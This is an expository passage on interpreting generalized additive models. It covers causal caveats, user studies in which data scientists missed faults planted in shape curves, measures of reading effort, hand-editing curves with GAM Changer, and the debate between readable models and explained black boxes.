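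Researchers using an additive model should check which features can stand in for each other, how many cases support each part of a curve, and whether other algorithms draw the same shape. A confidence interval shows how much a curve might vary by chance, but usually for only one algorithm. Researchers should also look for interactions, because a single curve can average two different patterns, as the curve for hour does in the bicycle rental data.

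The hardest question to answer is what would happen if somebody changed the feature. *Causal isotonic regression* (2018) defines a curve for this that gives, at each value of the feature, the average outcome if everyone in the population had that value. A GAM's curve instead compares people who have different values. Heavy card users may default more because they are short of money, and cancelling their cards would not change that. The asthma curve can mislead readers in the same way.

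*Causal Estimation with Functional Confounders* (2021) sets out two conditions for estimating a causal effect from records like these. The data must include every confounder (a common cause of the feature and the outcome), and the feature must still vary enough among people with the same confounders. Accuracy tests cannot check the first condition, since a model can predict well because a feature stands in for a missing cause. The second condition fails when the feature is an exact copy of a confounder, as when monthly income does not vary among people with the same annual income.

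An analyst also has to leave out features that the change would affect. If a higher income reduces default partly by reducing card use, a model that holds card use constant will understate the benefit of raising incomes. The change also has to be specific enough to have one effect. Researchers disagree about whether a change in body mass index meets this requirement, because people can lose weight through exercise, surgery or illness, which have very different effects on health.

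## What people understand from the curves and how they correct them

In experiments, even professional data scientists often failed to check a GAM's curves against what they knew about the data. Many accepted graphs that should have worried them.

### Data scientists and planted faults

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company one of two equally accurate models that predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six saw the graphs of a GAM made with InterpretML. The other five saw a black-box model, LightGBM, explained by SHAP, a popular post-hoc method. SHAP divides each prediction among the features, giving each one the average change it makes to the prediction over all the orders in which the features could be added.

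The team had planted faults in the data. One imitated a common way of filling in missing values: for 10% of the people with high incomes, the team replaced the real age with 38, the average. A made-up example shows how much this can distort a curve. Suppose 2,500 of 10,000 people have high incomes, and 250 people are 38, of whom 80 have high incomes. Changing the ages of 10% of the high earners, or 250 people, adds about 240 people to the 38-year-olds, and the share with high incomes at that age rises from 32% to about 65%.

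The model's predictions therefore had a spike at 38. One GAM user saw it and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The number of participants who noticed each problem was:

| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Three names for the same kind of employer, such as "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two columns, so that each looks less important | 3 of 11 |
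| Working hours cut into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| A model of 1994 data may not work today | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

A person can spot the last two problems without reading a curve. Participants noticed the four that appeared in the features' graphs only 11 times out of a possible 44, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. They still rated their confidence in understanding the graphs at 5.6 out of 7.

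People who look for faults can find real ones in the curves, such as the drop in risk at a filled-in blood-oxygen value and the heart rates recorded as zero, both mentioned earlier. But the experiment suggests that most people who check a graph can miss a fault that is plainly visible on it.

### What the vertical axis means

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists with the same models. About half saw manipulated charts, with feature names rearranged so that the least important features looked like the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, and among them GAM users were more sceptical than SHAP users. But the manipulation did not significantly change how ready people thought the model was for deployment. Across all groups, about two thirds rated it as ready.

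The GAM users read values off the charts more accurately than the SHAP users and reported less mental effort. This is some of the best evidence that a GAM's graphs are easier to use than post-hoc explanations. However, the two groups saw different styles of chart as well as different models, so the advantage may come partly from chart design. Several of the researchers had also helped develop InterpretML.

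Reading a value is easier than knowing what it means. For the graphs of single features, only 1.9% of participants could accurately describe the vertical axis, and another 7.5% were partly right. About 43% just repeated the axis title, and nearly half did not understand the axis at all. These figures combine GAM and SHAP users. Many who were wrong thought the axis showed the model's prediction or the person's actual outcome. A lender who mistook it for the prediction could read the loan applicant's +0.9 for heavy card use in the first section as a 90% risk of default, when the applicant's predicted risk was 21.4%.

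People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, though the team had not planned this analysis. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found a similar difference when they watched and interviewed 23 data scientists. Novices used interpretability tools out of curiosity, while experts cared more about efficiency and were more cautious. These observations describe how people work, but caution is useful only if it helps them find more faults.

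### Putting a number on reading effort

Researchers often count features or terms to describe a model's readability. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) instead counts "visual chunks", the stretches of a curve between its turning points. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has two turning points and so three chunks.

To link this count to effort, they timed 305 people studying graphs from a model of house prices. Each person saw 4, 8 or 12 features and knew they would have to remember the graphs. The team fitted a formula for the logarithm of the reading time. If it used natural logarithms, each additional curve with the usual three or four chunks increased reading time by about 15%, each straight-line graph by about 7%, and each bar showing the slope as a single number by about 5%. Going from four curves to twelve would then roughly triple the reading time.

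The experiment provides much less evidence about jagged curves. Nearly all its curves had a similar number of chunks, so the effect of extra turns was hard to separate from the effect of extra graphs. When the formula included both, more chunks went with shorter reading times. The formula explained only about a third of the variation between people.

In a larger experiment with 398 people, Abdul and colleagues compared three versions of the house-price model: a bar chart of linear weights, a full GAM, and COGAM, a compromise that smooths the curves, turns nearly straight ones into bars and can drop weak features. The full GAM took longest to read, and people reproduced its curves least accurately from memory. But with the graphs in front of them, GAM users gave the most accurate answers to questions such as how much the price would change if a feature rose from one value to another. Bar-chart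 users were the least accurate. They had to multiply a weight by the size of the change, while GAM users could read two points off a curve.

The most readable version therefore depends on the task. A doctor who has to remember a risk score at the bedside might do better with the simpler chart, while a loan officer who can see the graphs on screen might do better with the curves.

Participants' own ratings did not reveal this. They rated the mental effort of all three versions about equally, at roughly 5.8 out of 7, although their reading times differed. The paper also contradicts itself about which version people found easiest to understand, so the measured results are more useful than the self-reports. These results apply to people who are good with charts, since participants had to pass a chart-reading test and only about a fifth of those who attempted the study did. Abdul and colleagues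 conclude that most lay users could not interpret such explanations effectively.

Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked 57 people to rate how much effort individual graphs seemed to take to read. Of the several curve properties compared with the ratings, the number of kinks, meaning local peaks and troughs, was the best predictor and explained about 86% of the variation in ratings across 144 plots. People report that jagged curves are harder to read, although the timing experiment could not show that they take longer. Neither result shows that people misread jagged curves more often.

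A kink count is easy to calculate for any finished model, so a developer could use it to choose between two equally accurate ones. But an EBM's curve can have hundreds of steps and many tiny reversals caused by noise, and a literal count gives each of these reversals the same weight as a large dip.

### Heat maps and engineered features

Neither measure covers heat maps. Abdul and colleagues note that a measure for them would have to account for how people perceive areas and small differences in colour. Error bands pose a similar problem, because they add two more lines to every graph.

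In the experiment with CALM described earlier, people did better with conditional curves than with heat maps, but they were asked only two questions per format. One was how many hours it would take for the predicted number of bicycle rentals to fall by 50. Ten of the 25 participants got it right with the curves and three with the heat maps. On the other question the gap was small, with 17 correct answers for the curves and 14 for the heat maps.

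Expertise did not help people read the heat maps. The 13 participants who called themselves advanced or expert scored 31% with heat maps and 65% with curves. Participants also said the curves were easier to use and gave them more confidence.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* also gives an example in which a person could hardly tell from heat maps whether the prediction falls every hour from 6 pm to 11 pm. With the curves, a reader can see that it does. With the GA2M, the researchers had to run all 17,379 rows of data through the model to find out. The prediction fell every hour on 97% of working days and 78% of days off.

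The number of features affects more than reading time. Kaur and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people found it easier to work out a model's predictions when it had few features. Seeing inside the model did not make people more willing to follow its predictions in general, but it could make them more likely to follow a mistaken one, because they had too much information to take in.

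Even a short list of smooth curves can be hard to interpret if the features have no plain meaning. The card-fraud data, with columns named V1 to V28, is an extreme case, and ratios are a milder and more common one. If a lender uses debt divided by income, an applicant's ratio doubles when the debt doubles or when the income halves. The curve gives both changes the same contribution, so a reader can't tell from it which made past borrowers riskier. Counts of features, chunks or kinks don't measure this problem, since a smooth curve over an obscure ratio scores as well as one over age.

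### Editing curves by hand

An analyst who does find a fault can often repair it without retraining the model. GAM Changer, a tool that Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) describe in *Interpretability, Then What?*, lets people redraw the curves on screen. The user selects part of a curve and can:

- move it up or down
- replace it with a straight line between its two ends
- make it rise or fall throughout, which imposes a monotone constraint
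- level it with the value at its left or right end
- set it to zero, so that the feature has no effect there

After each edit, the tool recalculates measures such as accuracy and AUROC and compares them with their values before the edit. The user can see the measures for everyone, for a chosen group such as women, or only for the people whose predictions the edit changes.

The last view matters because most edits affect few people. If an edit changes the predictions for 50 of 10,000 patients, overall accuracy can change by at most half a percentage point, even if all 50 go from right to wrong. The tool also shows what the affected people have in common and records each change with the reason for it, so that a colleague can review or reverse the change.

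Physicians used GAM Changer on models of pneumonia and sepsis risk. In the pneumonia model, they expected the risk of death to rise gradually between the ages of 81 and 87, so they replaced that part of the age curve with a steady increase. The tool also makes it simple to remove a misleading term, such as the one for asthma. Seven data scientists who tried it said it was easy to use and suited their work, but their opinions do not show that their edits improved any model.

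### When the editor is wrong

An edit can put the editor's own mistake into the model, and the accuracy figures may not reveal it because the data used to measure accuracy may be faulty too. Suppose an analyst lowers the spike at age 38 to the level of the ages on either side. Predictions for people who really are 38 improve, but accuracy measured on the faulty data gets worse. In the made-up example, 65% of those recorded as 38 have high incomes and the edited model would predict about 32%, so an editor who relied on the accuracy figures would undo a good repair.

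People who edit the curves can also remove real effects. Physicians have good reason to expect the body to age gradually, but some jumps in risk at round-numbered ages probably reflect real differences in treatment. Smoothing such a jump makes the model worse at predicting deaths under the usual care, but it may be the right choice if a hospital uses the model to decide who needs care.

People are also good at finding reasons for whatever a graph shows. One participant in the survey by Kaur and colleagues thought the model was right to give widowed people a higher chance of a large income, because they are more likely to inherit. Someone who can explain a false pattern this easily will leave it in the model, and could also find a reason to delete a true one.

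Expert changes can measurably reduce a model's performance. In the wind-farm study described earlier, the expert version of the model saved less in simulations than the automatic one. An operator might still prefer the expert version if the automatic one's strange rules could fail in conditions that the simulations did not include.

Concurvity also makes the curves harder to correct. If the model has spread an effect across correlated features, an editor who flattens one feature's curve removes only part of that effect.

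### Readable models or explained black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones. Her main reason is that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because one that matched the black box in every case could replace it. The explanation must therefore be wrong about some people, and nobody knows which ones. She also argues that a readable model can often be about as accurate as a black box on data with meaningful features, so there may be little to gain from accepting this risk.

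The case for the black box is strongest where it really is more accurate. In September 2026, Selbæk and Hammer tried to measure what people give up with each choice. They reasoned that an explanation of how a model uses its features should be good enough to rebuild the model's predictions. For each case, they read every feature's effect off the explanation and added up the readings, as a person with the graphs would. They fitted only a constant.

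One of the explanations was partial dependence, which draws a curve for each feature from the black box's average predictions, much like the first step of PRiSM. SHAP and LIME give separate numbers for each case, so the team sorted the cases into 20 bins by feature value and averaged the numbers in each bin to get curves.

They used 13 public datasets on subjects such as wine, diabetes and spam, and explained four kinds of black box: random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. On the eight datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the average AUROCs were:

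| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of the four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Spline GAM trained on the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Curves rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Partial dependence curves | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Curves rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer argue that these results are some evidence against Rudin's position, because the black box's AUROC is 0.017 higher than the GAM's and its SHAP curves carry nearly as much information about the outcome as the GAM does. They add that their test can't settle the dispute, because it does not measure whether people can audit or contest a decision.

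The black-box figure is an average over four models, so an analyst who picked the best of the four for each dataset would probably gain more than 0.017. But the GAM had no terms for pairs of features, and an EBM with a few such terms, shown as heat maps, might have narrowed the gap.

A more serious objection is that a set of curves can predict the outcome well without describing the black box well. The team found that, on average across all 13 datasets, predictions rebuilt from the SHAP curves explained 80% of the variance in the black box's own predictions, compared with 70% for partial dependence and 54% for LIME. A GAM's curves explain 100% of the variance in its own predictions. These averages support Rudin's point about faithfulness. If a black box refuses an applicant, the reason may lie in the 20% that the SHAP curves miss.

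The theory behind the test depends on the features being independent. In that case, the partial dependence curves are the black box's main effects, and their sum misses only the interactions. Real features are rarely independent. If rent closely follows income, the partial dependence curve for income includes predictions for people with very high incomes and very low rents. The black box was trained on almost no such people, so its predictions for them may be far off and distort the curve.

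The team checked this on artificial data by letting a computer stretch or shrink each curve to fit the black box better. The adjustment made almost no difference when the features were independent. When the features had a correlation of 0.85, it raised the explained variance by 59% for the neural network and 4% for the random forest, whose predictions stay closer to those it learned from the data.

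Selbæk and Hammer estimate that dependence between features causes a loss of only 1% to 2% at the correlations typical of real tables. Their own results suggest this is too optimistic. On the 13 real datasets, the same adjustment raised the share of variance that partial dependence explained from 70% to 81%, although other errors in the curves may account for some of the gain. They also excluded a dataset on which partial dependence had failed badly for one black box, because that dataset dominated the averages. Excluding it probably makes partial dependence look more reliable than it is.

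The test involves no human readers. Selbæk and Hammer point out that an explanation could score well while spreading its information over forty features, which would make it useless in practice. The survey of data scientists suggests that people read a GAM's graphs more accurately than SHAP's, but that neither stops them from trusting a bad model.

Someone who finds a fault in a GAM can change its predictions by redrawing the curve. Redrawing a SHAP graph doesn't change the black-box model it explains, so a hospital that found a pattern like the asthma one in such a model would have to retrain it, add a separate rule to override it, or stop using it.
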